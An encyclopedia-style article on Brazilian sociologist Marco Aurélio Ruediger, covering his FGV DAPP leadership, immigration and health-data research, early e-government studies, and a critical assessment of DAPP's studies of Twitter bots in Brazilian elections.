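# Marco Aurélio Ruediger: career, research and public roles

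## Education, government posts and the direction of FGV DAPP

Marco Aurélio Ruediger is a Brazilian sociologist who works on public administration, the internet and democracy. His career has centred on Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private foundation in Rio de Janeiro that runs schools and research centres. He directed FGV's Department of Public Policy Analysis, known by its Portuguese initials as FGV DAPP, whose studies of automated Twitter accounts drew wide attention in Brazil. He now heads the school of communication that grew out of the department. He also sits on an advisory council of the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral (TSE), the court that organises Brazil's elections and rules on disputes about them.

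FGV is legally a private institution, founded on 20 December 1944. According to the opening pages of FGV DAPP's 2015 report on immigration policy, *Análise e avaliação do desenvolvimento institucional da política de imigração no Brasil*, its purpose is to work in the social sciences, chiefly administration, law and economics, for the country's development. It has close ties to government. Ministries commission research from it, and its board of curators in 2015 included representatives of the states of Bahia and Rio Grande do Sul, alongside the banking federation and several large companies.

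### Degrees and public posts

The main sources on Ruediger's education are two short institutional biographies. *Marco Ruediger*, on the site of FGV Comunicação, the school he heads, lists a doctorate in sociology and a master's degree in policy analysis and management but does not name the universities. *Marco Aurelio Ruediger*, from ESMPU, the school that trains Brazil's federal prosecutors, names them. He earned the master's at the New School for Social Research in New York and the doctorate at the Instituto Universitário de Pesquisas do Rio de Janeiro (IUPERJ), a graduate institute for the social sciences. Neither biography gives the year of either degree or the subject of the thesis.

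Ruediger held a doctorate and was teaching at EBAPE, FGV's school of public and business administration, by late 2002. His article on electronic government, *Governo eletrônico e democracia*, appeared in the September to December 2002 issue of the journal *Organizações & Sociedade* with the byline "Professor Doutor da FGV/Ebape". Neither biography gives the dates when he joined and left EBAPE.

Ruediger's ESMPU biography also lists him as director of information for the city government of Rio de Janeiro and undersecretary of public administration for the state of Rio de Janeiro. An undersecretary ranks below a state secretary, who is roughly the state's equivalent of a minister. The biography gives no dates or duties for either post, and FGV's own biography omits both. The 2002 article examined a Rio de Janeiro state agency responsible for electronic government, but without dates it is unclear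 whether Ruediger wrote about the state administration as a former official, a serving one or an outsider.

### How DAPP began and how it worked

FGV created DAPP in 2012, according to FGV Comunicação, and Ruediger was directing it by the end of that year. He signed the foreword to FGV Projetos' *Imigração como vetor estratégico do desenvolvimento socioeconômico e institucional do Brasil* (2012) as DAPP's director, together with Cesar Cunha Campos, the director of FGV Projetos, the foundation's unit for technical and advisory projects. The book, the first in a series of policy studies, has a library record from October 2012. Ruediger quite possibly helped to set up the department, but FGV Comunicação names no individual founder, and the biographies call him its director, not its founder. He still held the post in September 2021, when he joined a group that the TSE had formed to follow the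 2022 elections, according to FGV Comunicação's *FGV DAPP's director participates in Election Transparency Observatory*.

The 2012 foreword presented the new department as a source of applied research, which FGV Projetos would combine with its own technical experience to put proposals on the national agenda. FGV later gave the department a broad mission of improving transparency and dialogue between the state and society and promoting national development. Shorter descriptions of the department shifted from the structures of government towards defining it largely by its data. In November 2014, FGV DAPP's *About DAPP* (2014) called it a "research boutique" for innovation in the structures of the state and in their relations with civil society. FGV's annual report on its work in 2016 emphasized the department's tools: "intensive use of social networks, public databases, and interdisciplinary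 knowledge."

The social media work drew mainly on Twitter and Facebook. According to FGV Comunicação, the monitoring combined linguistics, sociology, communication, statistics and information technology because the team had to collect and organise a very large volume of posts and also interpret them. Counting keywords does not show what posts mean, since people mock and quote what they oppose. The same group applied these methods to any question of public policy that people were discussing online. People who post about politics are not a cross-section of Brazilians, so even a well-run study of this kind describes the debate on a platform and cannot replace an opinion poll.

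Public databases were DAPP's other main material. DAPP combined figures that government offices already held and published them in a form non-specialists could read. The two lines of work needed different skills and fail in different ways. An official series can be incomplete, or two offices can count the same thing differently, as DAPP found with dengue fever.

Much of this work was for outside clients and funders. The labour ministry commissioned research on immigration. Greenpeace Brazil used the department's analyses of public debate in planning its own activities. Facebook funded a study of hate speech around the 2020 elections, the only South American project among the 25 it chose in a worldwide call. Such commissions are ordinary for an applied research centre, but it is important to know who paid for a given study, especially when the funder is also part of its subject.

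### Immigration policy

Immigration was the first subject DAPP published on, and its work there moved from a general argument to proposals that a government could adopt. In a 2012 study, DAPP argued that Brazil was short of highly qualified people in strategic industries. The country had invested too little in education in earlier decades, and new spending on schools takes years to produce engineers. Meanwhile, Brazil was passing through its "demographic bonus", the period in which people of working age make up an unusually large share of the population. Skilled immigrants could cover part of the shortage before that period ended. DAPP was also concerned that, as Brazil spent more on advanced research, it risked paying to train people whom richer countries would then recruit.

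To support this, FGV Projetos profiled the immigrants already in Brazil and examined the country's demographic prospects and the skills problems of Russia, India and China. The study also looked at unemployment in Europe, to show that there were qualified people abroad whom Brazil might attract, and mapped the Brazilian offices and procedures that dealt with immigration. It produced nineteen guidelines. Most are general, such as protecting migrants' human rights and integrating them into Brazilian society. The most concrete is to create a new immigration agency to coordinate the ministries that shared the work.

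According to the study, immigrants with mid-level qualifications did in some cases compete with Brazilians for scarce jobs, but highly qualified immigrants were still few and would fill posts for which Brazilian candidates were lacking. The second claim depends on evidence of which posts those were. Three years later, DAPP recommended that the government periodically map labour shortages, which suggests that no adequate measure yet existed.

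That recommendation comes from the 2015 report, which DAPP prepared for the Ministry of Labour and Social Security. Ruediger coordinated a team of eight researchers. They analysed data on immigrants' schooling, origins, jobs and places of residence, compared other countries' policies, and gathered the views of human resources managers, trade unionists and immigrants. They also used process mapping, which traces an application from office to office and records each step. This can add to statistics on how few skilled foreigners arrive by showing where applications get stuck. It can't show how many people never applied because of what they had heard about the process.

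FGV DAPP now made much more specific proposals, drafting eight changes to Bill 2516/2015, an immigration bill then before the Chamber of Deputies. One would have introduced a points system, under which people needed a minimum score on a weighted list of desirable characteristics to apply. Others would have let students convert their visas into work visas, allowed the government to tie a visa to a region or state, given spouses the right to work, and created a permanent visa for founders of technology start-ups. FGV DAPP also made fifteen administrative recommendations, ranging from online booking of consular appointments and easier recognition of foreign degrees to a common standard for the databases of the labour ministry, the foreign ministry and the Federal Police.

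The 2015 summary does not recommend the new agency proposed in 2012. Instead, the report proposed writing the existing National Immigration Council into the law as the body that sets the rules. This has practical merit, since amending a bill already in Congress is easier than building an agency. But the report lists the council's president among the officials of the ministry that commissioned it, so the ministry had an interest in the recommendation. The recommendation may still be right, but it should also be supported by someone independent of the report.

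Ruediger and four co-authors summarized the research in *Analysis and evaluation of Brazilian work-led immigration policy* (2017), a paper on immigration for employment written for a congress of the International Institute of Administrative Sciences in Aix-en-Provence. According to the paper, the Brazilian government partly implemented the recommendations through Decree 8757 of 2016. This is the clearest claim of practical influence in DAPP's work outside elections, but it comes from the people who made the recommendations, and "partly" could mean a lot or very little. A match between a proposal and the decree also wouldn't prove that one led to the other, particularly since Congress was debating a bill on the same subject. Still, some influence is likely, because the ministry had commissioned the study and received the results before the decree.

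The department continued to work on migration afterwards. *Other work*, a publication list kept by one of Ruediger's co-authors on the 2017 paper, includes a study of Venezuelan immigration and the economy of Roraima, the northern state on the Venezuelan border. DAPP produced the study with a migration observatory and the state's federal university, and the United Nations refugee agency and ESMPU funded it. The list also includes a simulator that estimates how different levels of immigration would affect Brazil's population and economy. Ruediger is not a named author of either.

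### Health figures, public budgets and open data

In 2016 DAPP opened a line of research called "Health in Numbers" to make health policy easier to follow using public data. It began with dengue fever, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. Researchers compiled case counts from different health authorities and found that they did not agree. FGV reports that the city of Rio de Janeiro's health secretariat had recorded 2,500 cases in January and February 2016, against 319 in the same months of 2015. The state's secretariat had only 246 cases for the city in 2016, while the city's own count was above 2,000. The two offices used different counting methods. The gap between their counts was at least eightfold, about as large as the increase over the year, so an official who compared the state's 2016 figure with the city's 2015 figure would have seen no epidemic.

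The same study calculated the execution rate of federal transfers for health surveillance in the states, which is the share of budgeted money that the government spends. Between 2013 and 2015 the rate "fell to less than half", which could mean below 50 per cent or below half its earlier level. On either reading, the government left much of the money for fighting epidemics unspent shortly before the 2016 outbreak. Budget figures alone cannot show whether the shortfall made the outbreak worse. DAPP also ran a pilot project with drones, which could look for breeding sites on closed properties that inspectors could not enter. FGV expected the drones to cover large areas quickly and at lower cost, but gives no measurements from the pilot.

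Work of this kind depends on governments releasing their data in a usable form, and DAPP studied that too. In 2018 it produced the Open Data Index for cities with Open Knowledge Brazil, an organisation that campaigns for open data. Data are open when anyone may obtain them, process them by computer and reuse them, so a scanned table on a city's website does not qualify, even though the public can see it. The index dealt with obstacles to open data at the local level, where some of the most important figures originate, as the dengue counts had shown. *Other work* credits the index to Davi Ventura, Natália Mazotte, Ariel Kogan and the list's own author. Ruediger's role, judging by the credits, was to direct the department that published it.

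## Early research on electronic government

In 2002, ten years before FGV created DAPP, Ruediger wrote two works on what happens when governments put their information online. The article in *Organizações & Sociedade* began as a conference paper. The essay *Governo Eletrônico ou Governança Eletrônica* won an honourable mention in a competition run by CLAD, the Latin American centre for public administration. The two works share a theory and many whole paragraphs but differ in their fieldwork. Ruediger studied a state agency in Rio de Janeiro for the article and used focus groups of internet users and public managers for the essay.

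### From cheaper information to electronic governance

In Ruediger's account, anyone who wants to influence a public decision needs time, contacts and some education to find out who will make it, how much money it involves and where the government will spend it. He links the difficulty of getting such information to "government failure". A government can make the information easier to get by publishing it online. If enough people then have it, he argues, they can arrive at shared preferences and act on them even without organising, and officials can use their reactions to correct policies.

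Ruediger cites an odd source on government failure, *Social Choice and Individual Values* by the economist Kenneth Arrow. Its main result is that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice among three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, even when everyone is perfectly informed. Easier access to information can still help people work out what they want and find allies, and most of Ruediger's argument depends only on that.

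Ruediger takes the idea of the public sphere from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is the part of social life in which people can form a critical public opinion. A government website that offers only services and a complaints office adds nothing to the public sphere. Ruediger blames such websites on the idea of the "citizen-client", which Brazil's administrative reform of the 1990s had promoted. Unlike a client, whose dealings with a supplier end when the service arrives, a citizen also has a say in what the state should do.

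The American philosopher John Rawls argued that social and economic inequalities are fair only if they benefit the least advantaged. In Ruediger's view, online government in Brazil plainly failed this test. Easier access to information went to people who already had contacts and schooling, so they pulled further ahead of everyone else. The argument is strong for political influence, where one group's gain is often another's loss, but weaker for services. If people with computers file their tax returns at home, the queue at the tax office gets shorter for those without. Ruediger does not consider that the worst-off could benefit in this way, as Rawls requires, even while the gap widens.

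In the essay, Ruediger distinguishes electronic government, which provides services and information over the internet, from electronic governance, which also lets citizens debate and influence public decisions. For example, citizens could discuss a bill before the government sent it to the legislature, follow the budget as officials spent it, and see who was responsible for each decision. He calls the result a "Digital Agora", after the public square of a Greek city. In the article, he uses "electronic government" for both and complains that the political part is missing.

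Ruediger did not dismiss the value of better services, such as shorter queues. He accepted that people who learn to demand good service as consumers might go on to demand more as citizens, but he thought it equally possible that they would come to see the state as just another company.

### The triple divide

According to Ruediger, international comparisons made Brazil look advanced because they counted internet users, and Brazil has a large population. He described the country as having a "triple divide". The digital divide is unequal access to the internet. The spatial divide is the tendency of resources to go to areas whose residents have social and political standing. He defines the social divide less carefully, but it covers the inequalities of income and schooling that leave many people unable to make much use of information even when they can get it. In his account, rich countries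 also had digital and spatial divides, but Brazil had the social one as well. That contrast is too sharp, since rich countries also have unequal incomes and schools, but inequality in Brazil was much greater.

Ruediger's article gives inconsistent figures for internet use in Brazil. Its table lists 16.84 million users in a population of 174.5 million, or 9.7 per cent, but he writes in the text that the share was under 5 per cent, against almost 50 per cent in Canada. The essay contains the same sentence, but its table lists only 6.1 million users, or 3.5 per cent, which is consistent with the text. He probably updated the table for the article and forgot to change the sentence.

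The corrected figure doubles Brazil's share, but the comparison still holds. Of the 14 places in the article's table, Brazil had the seventh-largest number of users and the second-lowest share of its population online. Argentina was slightly ahead with 10.4 per cent, and Venezuela was last with 5 per cent. Because the counts come from different research firms, the small gap between Brazil and Argentina means little, and the difference between 6.1 million and 16.84 million does not measure growth.

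Ruediger compared two maps of Rio de Janeiro to show the divide within a single city. One shows the level of human development in each neighbourhood. The other shows internet use, based on the postcodes of people who answered a 1998 survey called C@dê. The neighbourhoods with the highest status also had the most users. He calls the correlation high but gives no coefficient, and survey respondents do not perfectly represent all internet users. The pattern is hardly in doubt, since using the internet at home required a computer and a telephone line. The maps are more useful for showing that the gap followed the city's existing geography, so that the neighbourhoods with the best infrastructure also gained most from online government.

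### The state agency in Rio de Janeiro

For his case study, Ruediger chose Proderj, the data-processing agency of Rio de Janeiro state, which was leading the state's work on electronic government. He interviewed its technicians and managers, as well as officials elsewhere in the state government who used its services, but he does not say how many interviews he conducted.

In 2000, Proderj's clients were dissatisfied, its computers were out of date, and the budget had no money for several vital projects. Other parts of the government, notably the traffic department, had built online services without it. That year a new state council for information technology widened the agency's mission. Proderj's managers cut the hierarchy to three levels, bought equipment and trained 900 employees. By the time of the study, its web directorate served 30 state secretariats and 70 other bodies, directly or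 indirectly, and the number of official mailboxes had grown from about 2,000 to 20,000. In 2001 the national development bank, BNDES, recognised the state's system as an important experience for Brazil.

Many of the case study's numbers come from the agency, and one pair looks wrong. The online police station reportedly had more than 6,000 visits a month and about 350 incident reports each working day. Over 21 working days, that would be more than 7,000 reports, exceeding the stated number of visits. The agency also reported that traffic on the government network rose from 100,000 visits a year in 1998 to 100,000 a day in 2000. Use clearly grew, but the exact rates are doubtful.

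Ruediger found real progress in services but little in citizen participation. Proderj had persuaded some departments to publish more useful data, and a few to reorganise the office routines behind their websites. The most promising project was Rio Simples, a portal that brought many state services together, but he saw a gap between building such a portal and enabling citizens to question the government's plans. The work also depended too much on particular people and on pressure from the top of the government, so a new administration could let it lapse.

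The agency's efforts to widen access were small. It had put public internet kiosks in 24 local development offices, all but one in the metropolitan region, and none suited people with physical disabilities. It also invited residents, 120 at a time, to introductory talks about the internet. Of the 720 people who had come, 5 per cent had an e-mail address and 7 per cent had ever been online. Ruediger concedes that this is not a scientific sample, and an introductory talk attracts beginners. The web directorate's managers thought he was exaggerating the problem, because people without a computer could use a neighbour's or one at work. This is a fair objection to counting only home connections, but the managers had no figures on how many people did so.

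He recommended that the state open the planning of electronic government to civil society and move Proderj from the administration secretariat to the governor's direct supervision. A broad public plan would make the project less dependent on whoever is in office, but putting Proderj directly under the governor could make the agency more dependent.

Ruediger treats Proderj as a proxy for Brazil, but one agency is too little evidence for that. He did not compare it with any of Brazil's 26 other state-level governments. Proderj was a praised agency, so if even it had done little for participation, it is reasonable to suspect that less successful agencies had done no better. But the case can't show how common its problems were. Ruediger also held posts in Rio's governments, which may have overlapped with the study, and this is another reason to want a second case.

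### The focus groups

In the essay, Ruediger approaches the same question through people's opinions. He held two focus groups of ten people each on 10 and 11 June 2002. The first was made up of internet users aged 25 to 45 from the city of Rio, and the second of information technology managers from public bodies and recently privatised utilities. All twenty belonged to classes A and B, the top of the scale Brazilian market researchers use. A moderator led the discussions while the researchers watched from behind a mirror and sent in written questions. For comparison, Ruediger also conducted an in-depth interview with a federal official in Brasília.

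The users could hardly imagine life without the internet, but only one of the ten often visited government or public utility websites. They described two governments, an efficient one online and a disorganised one offline. Good websites did not make them trust the state more, and some thought a website made it easier to falsify the accounts. They also distrusted much of what they read online and checked it against television, newspapers or the sites of large media companies. Years later, Ruediger returned to the reliability of online debate when he studied its manipulation.

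When discussing participation, one user called the internet "a facilitator, not a motivator". The moderator brought up a chain e-mail that everyone in the group had received, urging people to switch off their mobile phones on a certain day in protest at high charges. One participant had wondered whether she would be the only fool to do it. This is a standard collective action problem, because the protest works only if many people join and nobody wants to join alone. An e-mail can spread the call easily, but it can't assure people that others will act.

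Ruediger attributes much of this reluctance to a weak civic culture, drawing on the political scientist Robert Putnam, who found that Italian regions with more civic participation had more effective governments. But the discussions also support a simpler explanation, that people don't complain because they expect no answer. One participant said she would not waste her energy if she got nothing back. The sites' most frequent users were satisfied with the results, and one had recovered a wrongful charge from the electricity company after a week of failed telephone calls. If this explanation is right, governments should start by answering the messages they get, because visible results would bring in more people. The users pointed to a successful neighbourhood vote that the television network Globo had run from street kiosks.

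The managers disagreed about the digital divide. Some believed that surveys missed people who went online at a neighbour's house, which one of them called "neighbour web". As evidence, one cited a school enrolment system that combined the internet with a free telephone line and had registered 300,000 of 1.5 million pupils. Another manager reported that 90 per cent of the queries to his company's virtual office came from a wealthy part of the city. The federal official expected the gap to shrink as computers became as cheap as televisions, and thought that a poorly educated person would already find a public terminal easier to use than a government counter. The official's argument is the best reply to Ruediger's use of Rawls, but it depends on the government providing the terminals and teaching people to use them.

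When the moderator asked about participation, the managers talked about suggestions for improving services. At least half had worked for left-wing administrations, yet some described citizens in much the same terms used in the reform that left-wing parties had opposed. All but one said their organisations had not redesigned their internal procedures to go with the new websites. The federal official explained that technical departments with little authority had built the sites, and he predicted resistance once electronic government began to change how offices worked.

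Groups like these can show what reasons people give and how they argue, and Ruediger makes no statistical claim for them. Their main weakness is that they included no one from the poorer classes and no one chosen for being offline. The essay therefore contains a good deal about why connected people stay away from government websites, but only other people's opinions about the excluded. Ruediger also planned to survey the 54 managers of electronic government in Brazil's 27 state-level governments and their capitals. This would have been a much better basis for statements about the country, but the essay appeared before he had results.

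### Later work and reception

In 2003, Ruediger followed the two works with the article *Governança democrática na era da informação* in the *Revista de Administração Pública*. In it, he repeated their central complaint that a government wastes the internet's potential to change politics if it only delivers services online.

Guimarães and Medeiros (2005) tested the idea on the federal government in *A relação entre governo eletrônico e governança eletrônica no governo federal brasileiro*. They treated Ruediger's electronic governance as the last stage of a process that begins with online services. In late 2003 they interviewed 27 people from government, business, non-governmental organisations and universities. They concluded that electronic governance was at an early stage and that citizens had little influence on federal policy through the internet. Their findings agree with Ruediger's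 in Rio and draw on a wider range of informants.

In *Governança Eletrônica no Brasil*, Sampaio used Ruediger's distinction to compare participatory budgeting in two cities in 2009. Participatory budgeting lets residents help decide how a city spends part of its money. Porto Alegre's website was good at informing residents and letting them monitor public works, while Belo Horizonte let them vote online. Sampaio argued that electronic governance needed both, and that people had to see their participation change something, a condition that fits well with the focus groups.

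Ruediger was early to publish on electronic government in Brazilian journals. In *Digital Democracy in the Administration Field* (2019), Pinho, Sampaio and colleagues searched 48 leading Brazilian journals and found 49 articles on electronic government and digital democracy from 2002 to 2016. They classed 25 as political, 18 as managerial and 6 as a mixture. Both of Ruediger's journal articles are in the political group. His 2002 article was one of the three earliest, and his 2003 article was the only one from that year. The count does not measure how far he influenced later articles.

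Official language also moved closer to Ruediger's view. According to Pinho and colleagues, the federal programme replaced "citizen-client" with "citizen" from 2004, though they do not credit him with the change. They report that, despite the new wording, Brazilians still used government portals mainly for private business, such as registering for civil service examinations.

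## Measuring automated accounts in Brazilian politics

In 2002, Ruediger complained that Brazilians had nowhere on government websites to debate what the state was doing. By the 2014 presidential election, many were debating it on Twitter, and FGV DAPP later studied how much of that debate came from automated accounts. It published its first results in August 2017 in *Robôs, redes sociais e política no Brasil*, with Ruediger as the first of eleven authors. According to FGV, he was later invited to a parliamentary hearing because of the bot studies.

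### The 2017 study

DAPP looked for bots (automated accounts, which use software to publish posts) in tweets about several political events, including Globo's televised debates before the first and second rounds of the 2014 election, the campaign to impeach President Dilma Rousseff, and the general strike of April 2017. Rousseff, of the Workers' Party (PT), beat Aécio Neves of the centre-right PSDB in the second round in 2014, and Congress removed her from office in 2016.

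DAPP counted an account as automated if, more than once, it posted two or more messages in less than a second. A person might do this once by accident, for example if a phone regains its connection and sends two waiting posts together, but is unlikely to do it repeatedly. According to *Das milícias digitais ao comportamento coordenado*, by Santos, Ituassu and colleagues, the method also considered whether posts came from automation platforms. These are outside programs that can publish through a Twitter account without anyone pressing a button.

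Bots produced more than 10 per cent of interactions in the 2014 election debate and more than 20 per cent of interactions among supporters of the 2017 strike. *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil* (2017), the English edition of FGV DAPP's study, also reports that bots produced more than 20 per cent of interactions among Rousseff's supporters during the impeachment protests and almost 20 per cent among Neves's supporters in the second round of 2014. The study is good evidence that bots were active on both sides, but its percentages are easy to misread.

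### What a share of interactions means

DAPP's summaries of the study do not define "interaction". It probably means a retweet, because a guide to FGV's methods uses the word alongside the retweet graph, a map of who reposted whom. It is also unclear whose retweets count, because DAPP describes the interactions as "provoked" by bots, which could include people retweeting a bot as well as bots retweeting people.

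On either definition, bots tend to post more than people do, so their share of interactions tends to be larger than their share of accounts. Santini, Salles and colleagues give both figures for the 2016 mayoral election in Rio de Janeiro in *A militância forjada dos bots*. Bots made up 5.4 per cent of the accounts in their data (3,101 of 57,616) but posted 13.1 per cent of the tweets (19,915 of 152,372), and 61 of the bots posted a fifth of the automated tweets. DAPP's figures therefore do not mean that one in five people supporting the strike on Twitter was fake.

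The 20 per cent figures also describe only one side of a debate. If the strike's supporters had produced half of all the interactions about it, and its opponents had used no bots, the share for the whole debate would have been about 10 per cent. DAPP did not always make this clear. In March 2018 it wrote that bots had produced up to 20 per cent of interactions at key moments such as the second-round Globo debate, but that figure seems to cover only Neves's supporters. The 10 per cent for 2014 may also be a peak. In the Portuguese summary, the bots "chegaram a gerar" that share, meaning that they got as high as that, but the English translation omits this sense.

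The claim became even broader outside DAPP. In 2018 the advertising trade site LBBOnline, citing DAPP, said that bots influenced nearly 20 per cent of all political discussions on social networks. DAPP had measured the bots' activity, not their influence, during particular events on one network.

A bot's retweet may reach nobody, or only people who already agree with it. To measure persuasion, researchers would need to know who saw the posts and how their opinions then differed from those of similar people who had not. Bots might also have indirect effects, by making a candidate look more popular or pushing a subject into Twitter's trending topics, but counting interactions does not measure those effects either. Santini and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the bots of 2016 prepared the ground for Jair Bolsonaro's victory in the 2018 presidential election, because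 they studied what bots posted in one city and had no data on voters.

### What the detection rule misses and catches

The one-second rule is strict, so the accounts it flags very probably use automation. But a bot can easily evade it by waiting two seconds between posts, and it also misses false accounts that paid workers run by hand. Santini and colleagues combined the rule with a test of whether at least 10 per cent of an account's posts came from automation platforms, and acknowledged that they could still have missed more sophisticated bots. DAPP's percentages may therefore understate the amount of automation. Bots are harder to detect today because operators can add random delays and have a language model word each post differently.

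The same percentages may be too high as a measure of manipulation, because much automation is harmless. DAPP noted that bots also publish news and handle customer service. Chagas (2026) studied the audiences of 14 Brazilian "civic bots", automated accounts associated with civil society organisations and data journalism. A test of posting speed cannot distinguish such accounts from those that a campaign runs in secret.

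Santini and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Of the 61 most active bots in Rio, 35 posted nothing but links to news media. Another six belonged to customers of the telephone company TIM, who had automated their accounts to collect points in a rewards scheme. Only 20 were political. The researchers suspect that the news links were camouflage, but 21 of the 35 accounts linked to a single outlet, as an ordinary news feed would. These proportions can't be applied to DAPP's data. If DAPP counted only retweets that bots made themselves, for example, accounts that just post headlines would hardly affect its results.

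The choice of test can also change the size of the gap between the two sides. Santos and colleagues examined accounts that had replied to candidates in the 2020 mayoral elections in five state capitals. They used PegaBot, a Brazilian tool that scores an account on its profile, its network of hashtags and mentions, the emotional tone of its words, and its timing. Two large communities stood out, one attacking opponents of Bolsonaro, then president, and the other supporting left-wing candidates. The first had more than twice as many bots as the second when judged by timing, but only about 1.4 times as many when judged by network.

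Santos and colleagues also complain that many detectors are opaque, so researchers cannot find out why the detectors disagree. This criticism applies less to the one-second rule, because anyone with the same tweets could reapply it.

### The accounts that shared campaign material in 2014

FGV DAPP's policy paper *Robôs, redes sociais e política no Brasil* (15 March 2018) re-examined the 2014 election to find out whose material the bots had spread. DAPP first used a different test, searching tweets about the presidential candidates for accounts that had posted identical text on the same date and at the same time. It found 699 accounts, which it described as leaning towards Neves. Of these, 508 were created on 2 or 3 August 2013 and published their last tweets between 5 October and 2 November 2014, around the two rounds of voting. The matching posts and dates are strong evidence that someone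 ran most of these accounts together as a botnet.

DAPP may not have been the first to find the accounts, since it mentions that unofficial websites had reported them at the time. One page it cites, published in November 2014 by the political site Conversa Afiada, already has the phrase "699 false profiles" in its address. DAPP is unlikely to have reached the same number by coincidence, so it may have started from an existing list and checked it. In that case, the posts and creation dates would be just as suspicious, but the number would not be an independent finding.

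One of the paper's figures must be wrong. It reports that 699 accounts made 773,703 posts, "an average of 419" each, but that total works out to about 1,107 per account. An average of 419 would require nearly 1,850 accounts. The English version, *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil* (Ruediger, Grassi et al., 2018), repeats both the total and the average. The case for a botnet doesn't depend on these two numbers, but neither is safe to quote without checking the data.

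DAPP then collected the last 200 tweets from each account and analysed the 30,000 links in them. It lists 383 shares of pages belonging to Neves's campaign or party, including an invitation to watch the Globo debate, and 401 shares of the website of Marina Silva, who came third in the first round and then endorsed Neves. Some of these posts urged people to vote for Silva in the first round, when she and Neves were rivals, which is odd for a botnet working only for Neves. The operator may have sold retweets to more than one client, or may simply have wanted Rousseff to lose. The listed shares make up less than 3 per cent of the links, and DAPP does not break down the rest.

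For Rousseff, DAPP reused the one-second rule and four datasets from the 2017 study, in which it found 16,877 automated accounts. Of these, 430 (2.5 per cent) had shared links to Muda Mais, a site supporting Rousseff, and 79 (0.5 per cent) had shared links to her official site. The 2014 datasets contained only 4,570 tweets and retweets with links to Muda Mais and 125 with links to the official site.

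Only the two debate datasets come from 2014, while the others cover the impeachment campaign and the 2017 strike. The 16,877 accounts should therefore not be described as the bots of the 2014 election, since DAPP may have classified some of them because of what they did long after the election campaign. DAPP notes that the profiles it used as illustrations were still active and behaved differently from 2014.

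DAPP also calls the 430 accounts a botnet, but on much weaker evidence. Each account met the one-second rule separately, and sharing a link to a campaign site does not show that they acted together. The paper gives the example of three identical messages that came from one original, but ordinary retweets look the same. Because DAPP found the two groups by different methods, the numbers 699 and 430 don't show which side relied more on bots.

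### From websites to contractors

To connect the links with the campaigns, DAPP looked up the websites' owners in the Brazilian domain registry. It then searched the financial accounts that parties and candidates had filed with the TSE, the electoral court.

The domain of Neves's site belonged to his party's branch in the state of Minas Gerais. The domain of Storm Security, a technology company, was registered to Neves's 2014 campaign. The tax number in that registration matched that of a firm called Storm Development, and the campaign's accounts recorded payments of R$168,000 to this firm in three instalments of R$56,000.

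In Rousseff's case, the evidence pointed to an advertising agency, Polis Propaganda. The PT's accounts listed five payments to it, totalling R$3.1 million. DAPP relied on a TSE injunction to connect the agency with both websites. Silva's coalition had told the court that Muda Mais was registered to Polis Propaganda, and that Digital Polis, which held Rousseff's official domain, was the agency's internet arm. DAPP treats the injunction as proof, but the passage it quotes is the coalition's argument. The TSE provided better evidence when it later fined Rousseff's coalition and Polis Propaganda R$30,000 for using Muda Mais as an illegal campaign site.

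Silva's domain belonged to her party, Rede Sustentabilidade. DAPP names no contractor in her case, although the paper's summary reports links between service companies and all three campaigns.

These records are good evidence that the companies had worked for the candidates or their parties, but they do not connect the companies to the bots. Anyone can post a link to a public website, including a volunteer or an operator who wants false accounts to look like real supporters. Storm Security advertised software development, websites and apps, so the payments could have been for ordinary technical work. The dated invoices from Polis Propaganda run from July 2013 to May 2014, months before the vote, so they show that the PT was a client but not what the later campaign bought.

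DAPP acknowledges the gap in notes beneath its diagrams of the Neves and Rousseff cases, which state that the analysis does not identify any purchase of bots by either campaign. But the captions refer to "suspected bots related to" each candidate, and the evidence appears under a heading about identifying the bots "and those responsible". A hurried reader could easily take this for an accusation. The paper should have included a reply from the candidates, parties or companies, or a note that they had declined to comment.

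### The Russian pictures

DAPP also examined 404 profile pictures from the 699 accounts. It describes the pictures of 17 accounts, which included Red Square, a car with a Russian number plate, the avant-garde writer Daniil Kharms, and cats with Russian captions. It inferred from these that someone had potentially bought or produced the service abroad, "above all in Russia".

The accounts may have come from a Russian supplier, or from a supplier elsewhere that copied pictures in bulk from Russian websites, where few Brazilians would recognise them. Several of the pictures were stock internet jokes, and one was a drawing by the French author Antoine de Saint-Exupéry that DAPP traced to the Russian Wikipedia. Investigators would need login records, telephone numbers or payment records to find out who ran the accounts, and DAPP had none of these. Even if the supplier was Russian, that would not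 imply that the Russian state was involved, though DAPP encourages that reading by placing a quotation about Russian interference in elections beside the pictures.

FGV DAPP's *The state of disinformation* (2020) gives stronger evidence of a foreign connection. The report describes 232 profiles that had been active in other countries and spread messages about Bolsonaro, Lula and false stories about paedophilia. Among the most influential were the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik and the accounts of American and Italian politicians. The owners of such accounts are known, so there is no need to guess from pictures. But these accounts are run openly, so their presence is weak evidence of bot activity.

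### The 2018 election

Before the 2018 election campaign opened, DAPP analysed more than 730,000 tweets from November and December 2017 and found bots in the main political camps. *Bots, social networks and politics in Brazil* (2018), DAPP's second volume of bot studies, covered debates about eight Brazilian politicians, the art exhibition Queermuseum, Paraguay's upcoming election and the trial of former president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. It reported "substantial use of bots" in all four cases.

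For Lula's trial, DAPP attributed to bots 5.5 per cent of interactions among his opponents and 5.1 per cent among his supporters, according to the news site Congresso em Foco. These figures are far below the 20 per cent of the earlier cases and too close together to show that one side used more bots. DAPP still took them as a sign that bots would be used heavily during the election.

The first televised debate, on 9 August 2018, gave little support to this forecast. In *#ElectionWatch* (2018), a series by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, Ruediger reported that bots had produced only about 3 per cent of interactions. Statements rated false by the fact-checking agency Lupa also had little effect on the wider conversation. One of the ten most popular articles, however, made the unverifiable claim that Twitter had removed mentions of Bolsonaro during the debate.

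Another 2018 report, FGV DAPP's *Bots, social networks, and politics in Brazil*, calls online disinformation strategies "as influential as ever". The 3 per cent figure does not refute this, since it covers one event and does not measure influence. It could mean that there were fewer bots than in 2014, that their operators had learned to avoid detection, or that more people had joined the debate while the bots posted as much as before.

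A different group's figures illustrate the last possibility. Congresso em Foco and the advertising agency FCB Brasil built a monitor called Trending Botics, which used Botometer, a bot classifier from Indiana University. Over one weekend in September 2018, it attributed 15 per cent of tweets with a pro-Bolsonaro hashtag to likely bots, against 5 per cent for his opponents' hashtag, #EleNão ("not him"). The numbers of automated tweets were close, 14,050 and 12,159, but the share was three times as high on Bolsonaro's side because the opponents' hashtag had many more human users.

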